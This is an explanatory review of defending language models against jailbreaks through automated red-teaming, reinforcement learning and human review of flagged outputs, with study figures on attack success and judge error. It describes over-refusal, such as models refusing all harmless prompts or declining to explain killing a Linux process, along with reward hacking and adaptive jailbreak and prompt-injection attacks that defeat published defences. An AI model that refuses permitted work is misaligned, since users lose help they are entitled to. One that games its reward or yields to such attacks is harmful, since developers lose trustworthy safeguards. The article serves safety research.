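# Combining reinforcement learning and human review to defend language models against jailbreaks

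## Jailbreaks, reinforcement learning and human review

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained or instructed it not to produce. Developers defend against jailbreaks with filters, written instructions and further training. Some proposals use a loop in which software generates attacks on the model, reinforcement learning trains the model to withstand them, and people check the outputs that an automatic judge has flagged.

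In a hypothetical example, a cinema chain instructs its chat assistant never to give away the ending of a film still on release. The assistant politely refuses to reveal the ending of a new thriller, but names the murderer when asked in different words. A program that scans the assistant's answers flags this one as a probable breach, and an employee reads the exchange the next morning and confirms it.

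The assistant is the defender model, the language model that the chain wants to train to withstand attacks. The rewording came from an attacker model, a second language model that the chain uses to write such requests. A judge is the model, program or person that decides whether a response is harmful, and "harmful" here covers anything the developer has ruled out, including spoilers for a thriller. A flagged output is an answer that the automatic judge marks as harmful. The employee's decision on that answer is a human verdict. It would have been a false alarm if the program had flagged a chat about the ending of a film from 1941, and a miss if it had let the murderer's name through.

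Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with people or with software, to find its weaknesses. The chain's defence is "proactive" because it finds and repairs a weakness before any customer uses it, whereas a reactive defence waits for a working jailbreak to circulate and then patches it. The chain repairs only the weaknesses its attacker model found, so a customer with a different idea may still get the ending.

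Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. If the cinema's assistant reads a web review with hidden text telling it to praise a rival chain, that is a prompt injection. If the hidden text made the assistant reveal the ending, the attack would also count as a jailbreak under the rule in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), which counts an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy. Developers may still train against both at once. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier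 LLMs* (2026) describes both forbidden requests and injections as conflicts between instructions that deserve different amounts of trust.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, each with a probability that depends on the model's parameters. So every possible response to a question has some probability. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities by having the model try responses and scoring them.

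Suppose the assistant receives the reworded question and the training program samples ten responses. Six give away the ending and score 0, while the other four don't and score 1. The average is 0.4, so each good response is 0.6 above the average and each bad one is 0.4 below it. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the good responses more likely and those of the bad responses less likely, in proportion to these differences. It then samples new responses to this question and thousands of others. Comparing each response with the average of its group is the idea behind Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training.

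If all ten responses withhold the ending, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training needs attacks that still succeed some of the time, so people or automated tools have to keep finding them.

Left alone, the procedure would chase the score wherever it led, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

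E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, E is the average over the model's own responses, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over the responses the model now gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's current probability to its starting probability. A response whose probability has risen from 5% to 50% contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, to that average. β sets how heavily training penalizes drift.

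The effect of β can be calculated exactly from a formula that Lambert (2025) derives in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the best attainable model, each response's starting probability is multiplied by e raised to the power r/β, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If an assistant begins by giving away the ending in 60% of its answers, the best attainable model still does so in 36% of them with β at 1, 17% at 0.5, and fewer than one in ten thousand at 0.1. These figures apply to the questions used in training, and the formula guarantees nothing about wordings that never came up.

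### Where the score comes from

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method that made this kind of training standard, in which people supply the score indirectly. Hired labelers ranked several outputs of GPT-3, an early large language model, for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which output the labelers would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. The labelers preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that a model better at following instructions may also be easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem.

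A judge model, which is a language model that scores each response against a written rule, can replace the reward model. So can an ordinary program, wherever code can check the answer. In the cinema example, a script could search each response for the murderer's name, though it would miss responses that revealed the murderer without using the name. A person could in principle score every response directly, but with ten responses to each of five thousand questions, a single pass would mean reading fifty thousand responses. People therefore tend to contribute earlier, by providing examples from which a reward model learns, or later, by judging a selection of flagged outputs.

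All of these scores are proxies for something that nobody can measure directly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formalises this as a true reward that training cannot access, so training maximises a proxy instead. If the proxy is optimised too hard, the training score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. The drift penalty is meant to limit this, although some recent models were trained without it. In safety training, an especially easy form to foresee is a model that refuses everything, because a judge that checks only for harm gives it full marks.

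### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a specified judge counts as having drawn out a harmful response. If the attacker model sends 200 reworded questions and the judge counts 30 spoiled endings, the rate is 15%. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate depends not only on the assistant but also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. Changing any of these four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

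In *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, a survey of jailbreak research, Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that studies judged responses using human readers, a toxicity classifier, language models, keyword searches and custom-built methods. Even equally accurate judges can report different attack success rates. Suppose 100 attacks draw out 50 harmful responses and 50 harmless ones. A judge that catches 45 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 15 of the harmless ones reports a rate of 60%. One that catches 38 and wrongly flags 8 reports 46%. Both classify 80 of the 100 responses correctly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use these same rates to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ when one judge errs differently on each system's answers.

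The number of attempts can matter even more. Many studies count an attack as successful if any attempt achieves the goal. An attack that works on 1% of attempts then has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 89% and 31% and concluded that the method with the higher rate was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that this method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the other had one.

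Any attack success rate has to be reported with a rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The cinema's assistant over-refuses if a customer asks what time the film ends and it declines to discuss endings. Lambert gives a real case from 2023, in which chat models declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, a routine way of stopping a program. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Without it, a defence that refuses everything can look perfect. Of the 16 defences that Mia and colleagues tested on a benchmark of plainly worded requests, two let through no harmful responses, but both also refused all 250 harmless prompts.

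Safety and over-refusal do not rise together across different models. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts. On one of their benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones.

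Within one model, under one kind of training, the trade-off can be steep. *TRACE* (2026) presents a training method against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. When the training penalty was raised for Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success fell from 31.32% to 23.63%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 12.15% to 47.52%. The untrained model had refused 5.48% of safe prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a possible explanation, which is that models often learn to suppress unsafe answers by refusing more broadly, and so also refuse harmless requests that share surface words with harmful ones. This trade-off is compatible with one model beating another on both measures, because developers differ in their data and methods. Raising a single penalty in a single model, however, may reduce attack success only by increasing refusals.

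### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set is a list of attacks collected in advance and kept the same for every defence. It takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat. Its weakness is that the attacks worked against earlier models, and a developer may have trained on them or on similar ones.

A fixed list of prompts, even a fresh one, can reveal a good deal about common failures, but its size means it reveals very little about rare ones. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no failures. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of this result, and a model that fails half as often has a 77% chance, so the result barely distinguishes them. If both failure rates were ten times higher, the chances would be 0.5% and 7%, and the result would be good evidence for the safer model.

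An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence it faces, as a determined outsider's would be. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, some of which trained the model against attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will hold once attackers have studied it.

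A failed adaptive attack can be stronger evidence of safety than a long list of passed prompts, provided the attack succeeds much more often against weak defences than strong ones. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack campaign breaks an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten. One failure of that campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list aimed at one-in-a-thousand harms. If the campaign broke both models nine times in ten, its failure would be no evidence of safety. An attacker model that learns during training is adaptive in this sense as long as it keeps facing the current defender. Co-training meets this condition because the attacker and defender learn in the same run, each against the other's latest version.

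## How the proposals combine attacks, training and human verdicts

Many defences against jailbreaks extend a procedure that *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) calls a common recipe. A red team attacks the model and collects the attacks that succeed, and the developer then trains the model further on those attacks. Human review adds a step in the middle, and repetition makes the procedure a loop. The cinema chain could run it like this:

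1. The attacker model writes 1,000 requests for the ending of a new film.
2. The assistant answers each request.
3. The automatic judge gives every answer a score.
4. Employees read some of the answers, such as the flagged ones, and decide whether each really gives away the ending.
5. A program turns the scores and human verdicts into rewards for reinforcement learning, or into labels for other kinds of training.
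6. The program retrains the assistant, the judge or both.
7. The chain tests the new version with fresh attacks and with harmless questions.
8. A manager, or a rule that the chain fixed in advance, decides whether to release it. The attacker model then starts on the released version.

Software can do nearly all of this work. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train three models in turn: an attacker, a defender and an evaluator. The evaluator gives the defender −1 for a harmful response, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a safe response that also helps the user. It learns from labels that several other models vote on, and experts check only the 3,000 examples used to measure its accuracy. Tan and colleagues want to avoid the cost and delay of manual annotation, though they also write that assessing harm relies heavily on subjective judgement and context. *Chasing Moving Targets with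 Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also uses a reward model or a classifier to score responses. Other proposals involve people more, at different steps.

### Where people enter the loop

People can supply the attacks that the software starts from. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop run by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor's staff collect new kinds of attack from customers, internal exercises, research papers and online forums. They supply at least 30 examples of each kind, and a group of language models expands these into about 4,000 training examples. Tan and colleagues need less new human work, because they combine 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with nine templates to get 1,800 starting prompts.

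An attacker model that earns reward for every success may learn attacks that no real outsider could carry out, so its attacks need to be checked during training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in a very large training run aimed mostly at prompt injection. The attacker may change only one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models check each attack against the rules, and invalid attacks earn zero reward. Staff assess how well these checks work.

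People can also check whether a scored success was real. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker model against the safeguards of a financial-services system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They checked early results by hand and found that scored wins could outnumber confirmed ones. Some wins were artefacts of the evaluation software, and in others the judge had credited the attack with breaking a rule it had not broken. They illustrate the second problem with an invented case in which the attacker tries to get a recipe for chocolate cake. The reply discloses somebody's email address and phone number but contains no recipe. The disclosure is a real failure, but rewarding the attack would teach the attacker the wrong behaviour, because the attack did not achieve its goal.

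Liu and colleagues turned some of these manual checks into a test for judges. They collected cases in which their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had wrongly credited a win, and tested whether a cheaper judge would reject them. They did not retrain the attacker with the cheaper judge, so their study doesn't show whether better verdicts produce better attacks. Their loop trains only the attacker, and someone would still have to use its attacks to fix the defender.

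People can also help build or check the automatic judge. For *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a small team labeled every prompt and response in a dataset as safe or unsafe, including jailbreak examples. The labels train a cost model, which works like a reward model, except that it scores harm and the defender is trained to keep the score low. *CHASE* (2026) reports a strong correlation (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation) between an existing judge's scores and human ratings of 100 prompt-response pairs. However, the 100 responses were a mixture of human-written, synthetic and untrained-model text. A judge that agrees with people on such a sample may agree less often on responses from a model that has been trained for hundreds of steps to get good scores from it.

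People can grade or rank responses instead of only labeling them safe or unsafe. OpenAI's labelers did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *SURE* (2026), crowdworkers first discard irrelevant or badly written responses to adversarial prompts. They then score the safety of the rest by counting how many required and optional elements of an ideal answer each one contains. *SURE* uses the scores for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples, and for preference learning, which trains it to favor the better of two responses. Scores give more information than a safe or unsafe label, but the workers have to read every response, including those a judge would not have flagged.

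At the end of the loop, someone decides whether to release the new version. According to *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes automating the work that follows automated red-teaming, a person usually still has to analyse the findings, design a fix and take it through a normal release cycle. Sangfor automates part of this process by using test scores to decide whether an updated model is fit to deploy.

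### Blocking an answer, correcting the judge and retraining the model

A developer can use a verdict on a single answer narrowly or broadly. The narrowest use is to block that answer. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this entirely with software. One model assesses what the user is trying to achieve, another assesses the harm in the response, and a third settles any conflict between them before the user sees anything. Across five kinds of threat, an average of 4.1% of attacks got through. The underlying model is still as vulnerable as before, so the protection is lost if anyone uses it without the checks. A person doing the third model's job would have to decide while the user waited, so the cinema's employee, who reads the exchange the next morning, could not block the answer.

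The same verdict can still correct the judge. The chain might lower the score at which the judge flags an answer, or add the exchange to the judge's training data. Either change affects every later answer the judge checks, and also the rewards if the chain uses the judge in training. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, argue that a reward model can become a single point of failure, because training with it does not teach the defender to avoid harm that the reward model fails to penalize. They therefore look for attacks that defeat the defender and the reward model together, and repair both, since repairing only the defender would leave the faulty reward model in place for the next round of training.

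Retraining the defender on human verdicts has the broadest effect of the three uses, because it can change answers to questions that no employee has read. It can also spread mistakes, because one wrong verdict on a harmless answer may teach the defender to refuse similar requests. A chain could use the same record of verdicts for all three, blocking doubtful answers as they arise, correcting the judge every week and retraining the defender every month.

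*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines blocking with periodic correction of the filters. The system sits between a company's employees and a language model, and much of its purpose is to stop employees from accidentally pasting in customer data or passwords. Input filters look for names of internal projects, similarity to the company's documents, and patterns such as card numbers. Depending on the risk, the system blocks the message, warns the employee or replaces the sensitive words with placeholders. Output classifiers look for biased or harmful answers and for breaches of company rules. The system tries to rephrase or regenerate a bad answer, and sends it to a human reviewer only if that fails.

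This kind of escalation saves reviewers from cases that software can settle, but an answer the classifiers never flag cannot reach a reviewer this way. For those answers, SafeGPT has a separate channel in which users report errors and the system prioritizes the cases it is least certain about. Reports of false alarms lead to new detection thresholds, and reports of misses lead to new terms and updated classifiers. The main language model never changes, so SafeGPT involves human feedback and retraining but no reinforcement learning of a defender.

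Desai and colleagues tested the system on three synthetic datasets. On simulated leaks of personal data, it caught 70.0% of the unsafe prompts with no false alarms, compared with 66.7% caught by simple pattern matching. On simulated business scenarios, it flagged 78.6% of the safe cases. They removed individual filters to see what each contributed, but never removed the human reviewer. They claim in the introduction that feedback reduces false positives by 34% a month, but they report no measurements over several months to support this. They also didn't test deliberate attempts to get past the filters. The paper is a useful description of how to arrange escalation, but it offers no evidence that escalation makes a model harder to jailbreak.

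### A production loop with reinforcement learning

Sangfor's loop includes both human confirmation and reinforcement learning. It retrains a guardrail, a small separate model that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless, and leaves the chat model behind it unchanged.

A round begins when the guardrail lets something harmful through. Customers report some of these failures. A program finds others by measuring how far each conversation lies from the guardrail's training data and grouping the unusual ones. Once a group has 30 members, the staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. If they confirm a new threat, they prepare the examples, which takes about two hours in all. Software then writes the training data, discards malformed or mislabeled items, keeps all the examples that the current guardrail classifies wrongly or with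 low confidence, and trains a new guardrail on them together with the data from earlier rounds.

The next step depends on the new guardrail's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms. If the guardrail scores below 90 on the new threat, the software goes back and writes more data. If it scores 95 or more, and its score on each earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 points, it qualifies for deployment. In all other cases, the software trains it with GRPO, penalizing misses more than false alarms. After two failed attempts, the staff take over.

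Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues document needed reinforcement learning. It raised the score on the new threat from 92.65 to 96.65 in one and from 93.46 to 98.44 in the other. Over two months in 2026, the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them over to staff. These results come from a working product, but they do not show how much the human step contributed. Ming and colleagues compared versions with and without reinforcement learning, but did not test one in which software alone confirmed the threats.

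Human verdicts in this loop also affect training only indirectly. A person confirms that a group of conversations is harmful, language models generate thousands of labeled examples from it, and the GRPO reward depends on those labels. One confirmation can therefore influence a lot of training without a person judging whether any particular response deserved its reward.

### The mixed reward

A more direct way to join human review to reinforcement learning is to let a human verdict replace the automatic score wherever there is one. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is then:

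R(x, y) = h(x, y) if a person has judged the response

R(x, y) = 1 − p(x, y) otherwise

Here h is 1 if the person found the response harmless and 0 if harmful, and p is the automatic judge's estimate of the probability that the response is harmful.

Suppose the assistant gives eight answers to one question. The judge rates seven of them as very likely harmless, so each earns a reward of 0.95, while the eighth is less clear and earns 0.60. The average is about 0.91, so training makes the eighth answer less likely. If an employee reads it and finds it harmless, its reward becomes 1, the average rises to about 0.96, and training makes the answer slightly more likely. If the employee finds that it gives away the ending, its reward drops to 0, and training discourages it nearly three times as strongly as it would have without the review.

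In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of this form with a second model in place of the person. Their main judge, Jev, is a cheap commercial model that returns only a probability. When Jev was at least 93% confident either way, they kept its score. Otherwise, a delegate, the language model GPT-4o-mini, gave a yes-or-no verdict that replaced the score. They trained two small models with this reward, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, twice each, and compared them with versions trained with Jev's scores alone.

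| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success on HarmBench | Refusal of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Jev alone, two runs | 4.0% and 15.3% | 25.6% and 15.7% |
| Jev with delegate, two runs | 2.3% and 9.7% | 49.7% and 39.3% |

The test is too small to distinguish the attack success rates with and without the delegate, but the rise in refusals is clear. On Qwen, the attack success rate in one of the two runs with the delegate was 23.7% after training, almost the same as the 24.0% before. All of these figures come from fixed lists of requests, so they give little evidence about attackers who adapt to the trained model.

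The delegate's own errors probably explain much of the extra refusal. Two annotators labeled 200 responses from late in the training of Llama with Jev alone. Among the cases on which Jev was unsure, GPT-4o-mini recognized 7 of the 9 harmful responses but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged 25.8% of the same harmless responses. A careful person might do better still and so avoid the rise in refusals, but Lee and colleagues never trained a model with a person as the delegate, and none of the other experiments above used one either. Human verdicts would also be noisy, since the two annotators agreed only a little more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

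Yes-or-no verdicts could also cause problems in training. In another version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to 0 or 1 before using it as the reward. In 92% of the groups of eight responses to a harmful prompt, all the rewards were equal, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The share was 70–75% when they used the probability itself. According to a separate model that monitored the training, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed also became more common, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A reviewer who can only answer yes or no would supply the same kind of reward. Graded scores like those in *SURE* might avoid the problem, but Lee and colleagues did not test a scale with intermediate steps.

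Putting a person in the delegate's place would slow training. Each training step in the experiment sampled 256 responses, about 100 of them to harmful prompts. Jev was unsure about 19.4% of a labeled test set. At that rate, a person would have to judge about 20 responses before training could move to the next step, and each run had 300 steps. A developer could instead collect verdicts in batches and apply them in the next round of training. By then the model may no longer give the responses that people judged, so the verdicts would be more useful as training data for the judge.

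### What happens to the outputs that nobody flags

In every design where people review only flagged outputs, they never see the harmful outputs that the automatic judge misses. Suppose that 100 of the cinema chain's 1,000 attacked responses are harmful, and that the judge misses 20 of these and wrongly flags 45 harmless ones. People would then review 125 responses, which would not include the 20 missed ones.

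| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

If employees review all 125 flagged responses and make no mistakes, they remove the 45 false alarms. They don't see the 20 misses, which were never flagged, so training rewards those as safe. The reported attack success rate falls from 12.5% to 8%, which changes it from an overestimate of the true rate, 10%, to an underestimate.

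Suppose the assistant gives ten answers to one question during training. Five withhold the ending, four name the murderer, and one gives the murderer away without using the name. The judge searches for the name, so it scores the four at 0 and the other six at 1. The answer with the hint is therefore 0.4 above the average of 0.6, and training makes it more likely by the same rule as the five good answers. An employee who reads the four flagged answers will confirm that they name the murderer, so no reward changes.

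Reviewing flagged outputs can only change a verdict from harmful to harmless. Human review can therefore reduce the mixed reward's pressure towards over-refusal, but it cannot lower the reward for harmful responses that the judge missed. If the chain also retrains the judge on the 125 verdicts, all 45 corrections will teach it to flag less, and it could end up missing more than 20 harmful responses.

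The gap may widen as the loop repeats. If training removed the 80 kinds of harmful answer that the judge catches and left the 20 that it misses, the next queue of flagged outputs would contain only false alarms, and the employees would reasonably conclude that the assistant was safe. Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this in their 11 runs with Jev's probability as the reward. The share of the remaining harm that Jev confidently passed rose in most comparisons. The amount of such harm, as measured by another model, still fell in all 11 runs. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Learning to avoid the harm that Jev caught apparently also reduced some of the harm that it missed. Missed harm therefore does not have to grow under this kind of training, but a reviewer who sees only flagged outputs cannot tell whether it has.

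The simplest remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged outputs as well. If the chain's employees read 100 of the 875, they can expect to find about two misses, with a 9% chance of finding none. Correcting two rewards would still leave 18 wrong, so an audit of this size does little to repair the training. It can be used to estimate the total number of misses, but only roughly. Two misses in 100 would suggest about 18 among all 875, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to about 60.

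An audit finds more if it concentrates on suspicious cases. Lee and colleagues used a second automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, to choose which responses people should read. Annotators found 13.3% of the responses that Jev passed with high confidence but Qwen3Guard marked as doubtful to be harmful, compared with about 0.1% of those that both judges rated safe. Sangfor's search for conversations unlike the training data serves a similar purpose by sending human reviewers traffic that the guardrail has let through.

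Zhang (2025), in *A Real-Time, Self-Tuning Moderator Framework for Adversarial Prompt Detection*, has a language model review every prompt rather than a sample. The model checks passed prompts and their responses for missed attacks, checks blocked prompts for false alarms, and then adjusts the list of criteria that the filter uses. People can read and edit the list, and no model needs retraining. On one set of attacks, adding the framework to an unprotected model cut the success rate from 63.1% to 3.1%. Refusals on a set of harmless and controversial prompts doubled, from 12.3% to 24.8%.

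Second judges often make the same mistakes as the first. In Lee and colleagues' study, annotators labeled as harmful ten responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one. Ten is a small number, and none of the responses was considered harmful by both annotators, so they may be borderline cases. Still, an audit that relies wholly on other models to choose its cases could miss harmful responses that those models also miss, so some of the sample should be random.

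Judges also differ in whether they more often pass unsafe responses or flag safe ones. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two people labeled 100 responses that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed. Of the judge's 14 errors, 13 were unsafe responses it had passed. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports a similar check with 76 responses of each kind, in which annotators considered about 11% of the flagged responses safe and fewer than 2% of the passed ones unsafe. Reviewing only flagged outputs would correct most of the errors in the second sample but only one of the 14 in the first. A developer who reads only flagged outputs cannot tell which kind of judge they have.

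## Early studies in which people judged the attacks

Before language models were good enough to judge one another's answers, people did most of the judging. Five studies from 2019 to 2022 had people attack a model and decide which attacks had worked, and most used those decisions as training data. The models are small and outdated, but the studies come closer than most later work to testing human review. Two trained filters without reinforcement learning. The other three dealt with chat models whose reward came from human judgements.

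### People against a filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers try to fool a program that labels messages as offensive or safe. The first version was trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers wrote messages they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger, and earned a point whenever the program labeled one safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. The worker who wrote a message also judged whether it was offensive.

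After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the filter on all the attacks so far and had workers attack it again. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one to succeed. In the fourth round, which had 3,000 messages, workers wrote replies within a conversation instead of single messages.

| Round | Latest filter under attack | Average score out of 5 | Messages that got through |
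|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | Retrained once | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | Retrained twice | 1.60 | 18.3% |
| 4 (replies in a conversation) | Retrained three times | 2.89 | 76.8% |

The workers had beaten a weak filter in the first round, so their failures in the third are some evidence that the filter had improved. They could also adapt their attacks, because they saw the filter's decision and could try again. But the gains did not carry over well to conversations, which the first three rounds had not covered. The size of the drop is unclear because the two measures for the fourth round are hard to reconcile. If 76.8% of messages got through, workers with two tries at each point should have averaged about 4.7 points, but they averaged 2.89.

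Retraining also gives a filter more data, which might help regardless of what the data contain. To check this, Dinan and colleagues trained a comparison filter on 3,000 offensive messages from other workers, who had no filter to beat. On held-out attacks from the first three rounds, the filter trained on attacks had an F1 score of 67.6 and the comparison filter 41.8. On the third round alone, the scores were 59.9 and 13.7. So training on attacks helped more than training on the same number of ordinary offensive messages, at least for detecting further attacks from the same rounds.

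This came with more false alarms. After three rounds, 29% of the Wikipedia comments that the filter flagged were harmless, compared with 15% for the original filter and 18% for the comparison filter. Training a chat model to satisfy such a filter would give it an incentive to over-refuse.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) found no such drawback in a narrower task. Their language model continued short story excerpts, and a filter had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors labeled 166,210 examples for the first version of the filter. Three rounds of attack then added 1,492 examples that people wrote unaided, 12,514 machine paraphrases of such examples, and 4,904 that people wrote with an editing tool. Contractors labeled these too. Each time the researchers added attacks, they removed the same number of ordinary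 examples, so every version of the filter trained on the same number of examples.

They measured robustness by the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure. With the editing tool, that time rose from 13 minutes against the first filter to 26 against the last. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, which is 2.2 times as long (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). In the main test with the tool, contractors did not know which version they were attacking. Two other people checked whether each success in that test really described an injury, with a third to break ties, which is a stronger check than letting attackers score themselves.

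On ordinary stories, the first and last filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The first rejected 25.5% of harmless continuations, and the last rejected 24.5%. The filter became more robust to attack without producing more false alarms, although it was strict from the start.

Doubling the attack time adds between 13 and 24 minutes, which is a modest defence against an attacker who needs only one success but matters more against one who needs thousands. The times also depend on who is attacking. The contractors' successes against the later filters were often borderline cases, but members of the research team found more obvious failures when they tried different ideas with the same tool.

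### Human preferences as the reward

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used people's judgements to train the chat model itself instead of a filter. Crowdworkers chatted with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, that offered two responses at every turn. Workers seeking help chose the more helpful response, and those red-teaming chose the more harmful one. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. As with InstructGPT, a reward model trained on these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

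For about five weeks, the team also updated the models roughly weekly. Workers compared responses from the newest chat models. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model, and used it to train a new chat model for the next round. They wanted to give the reward model examples of very good responses, which were scarce in the early data. Reinforcement learning pushes a chat model towards high-scoring responses, which the reward model scored least reliably. Workers' choices also became harder to predict as the responses improved. The final reward model predicted them correctly 74% of the time on the earliest data and 67% on the latest.

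To test the value of fresh comparisons, Bai and colleagues trained one chat model with about 44,000 early comparisons and another with the same number drawn equally from the early data, a middle stage and the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model with the fresher data. This is good evidence that judgements of a model's current responses are more useful than the same number of older ones, which is a reason to keep collecting human judgements after the first round.

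This evidence is only about helpfulness. The weekly updates added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming data, and the equal-sized test used only helpfulness data. Running the same loop on jailbreaks might bring the same benefit, but nobody in this study tried it.

The evidence on harm comes from a cruder comparison, in which models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This supports including human judgements of harm in training, but it doesn't show how much they add to those of an automatic judge.

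The harm data also led earlier versions of the chat model to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to the instructions, which had red-teaming workers always choose the worse response and continue the conversation from it. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and the model could easily score well by flatly refusing. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and recommended that others ask workers to choose the better response.

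### When the attackers and the reward model disagree

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, studied attacks on Anthropic's models in more detail. Their work shares models and data with that of Bai and colleagues, so the two are not independent. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks. The targets were four types of model, each in three sizes:

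- a plain language model;
- the same model with example conversations in its prompt that show helpful, honest and harmless behavior;
- a version that writes 16 responses and offers the two that a reward model scores as least harmful;
- a version trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the same reward model.

The reward model was trained on workers' choices during attacks on the largest prompted model. The study therefore covers one full cycle of human attacks, human choices, reinforcement learning and new human attacks. Workers did not know which model they were attacking. At the end of each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and across all models they reported success about 35% of the time.

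The researchers measured the outcome by the reward model's scores and by the workers' own ratings. According to the scores, only the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model.

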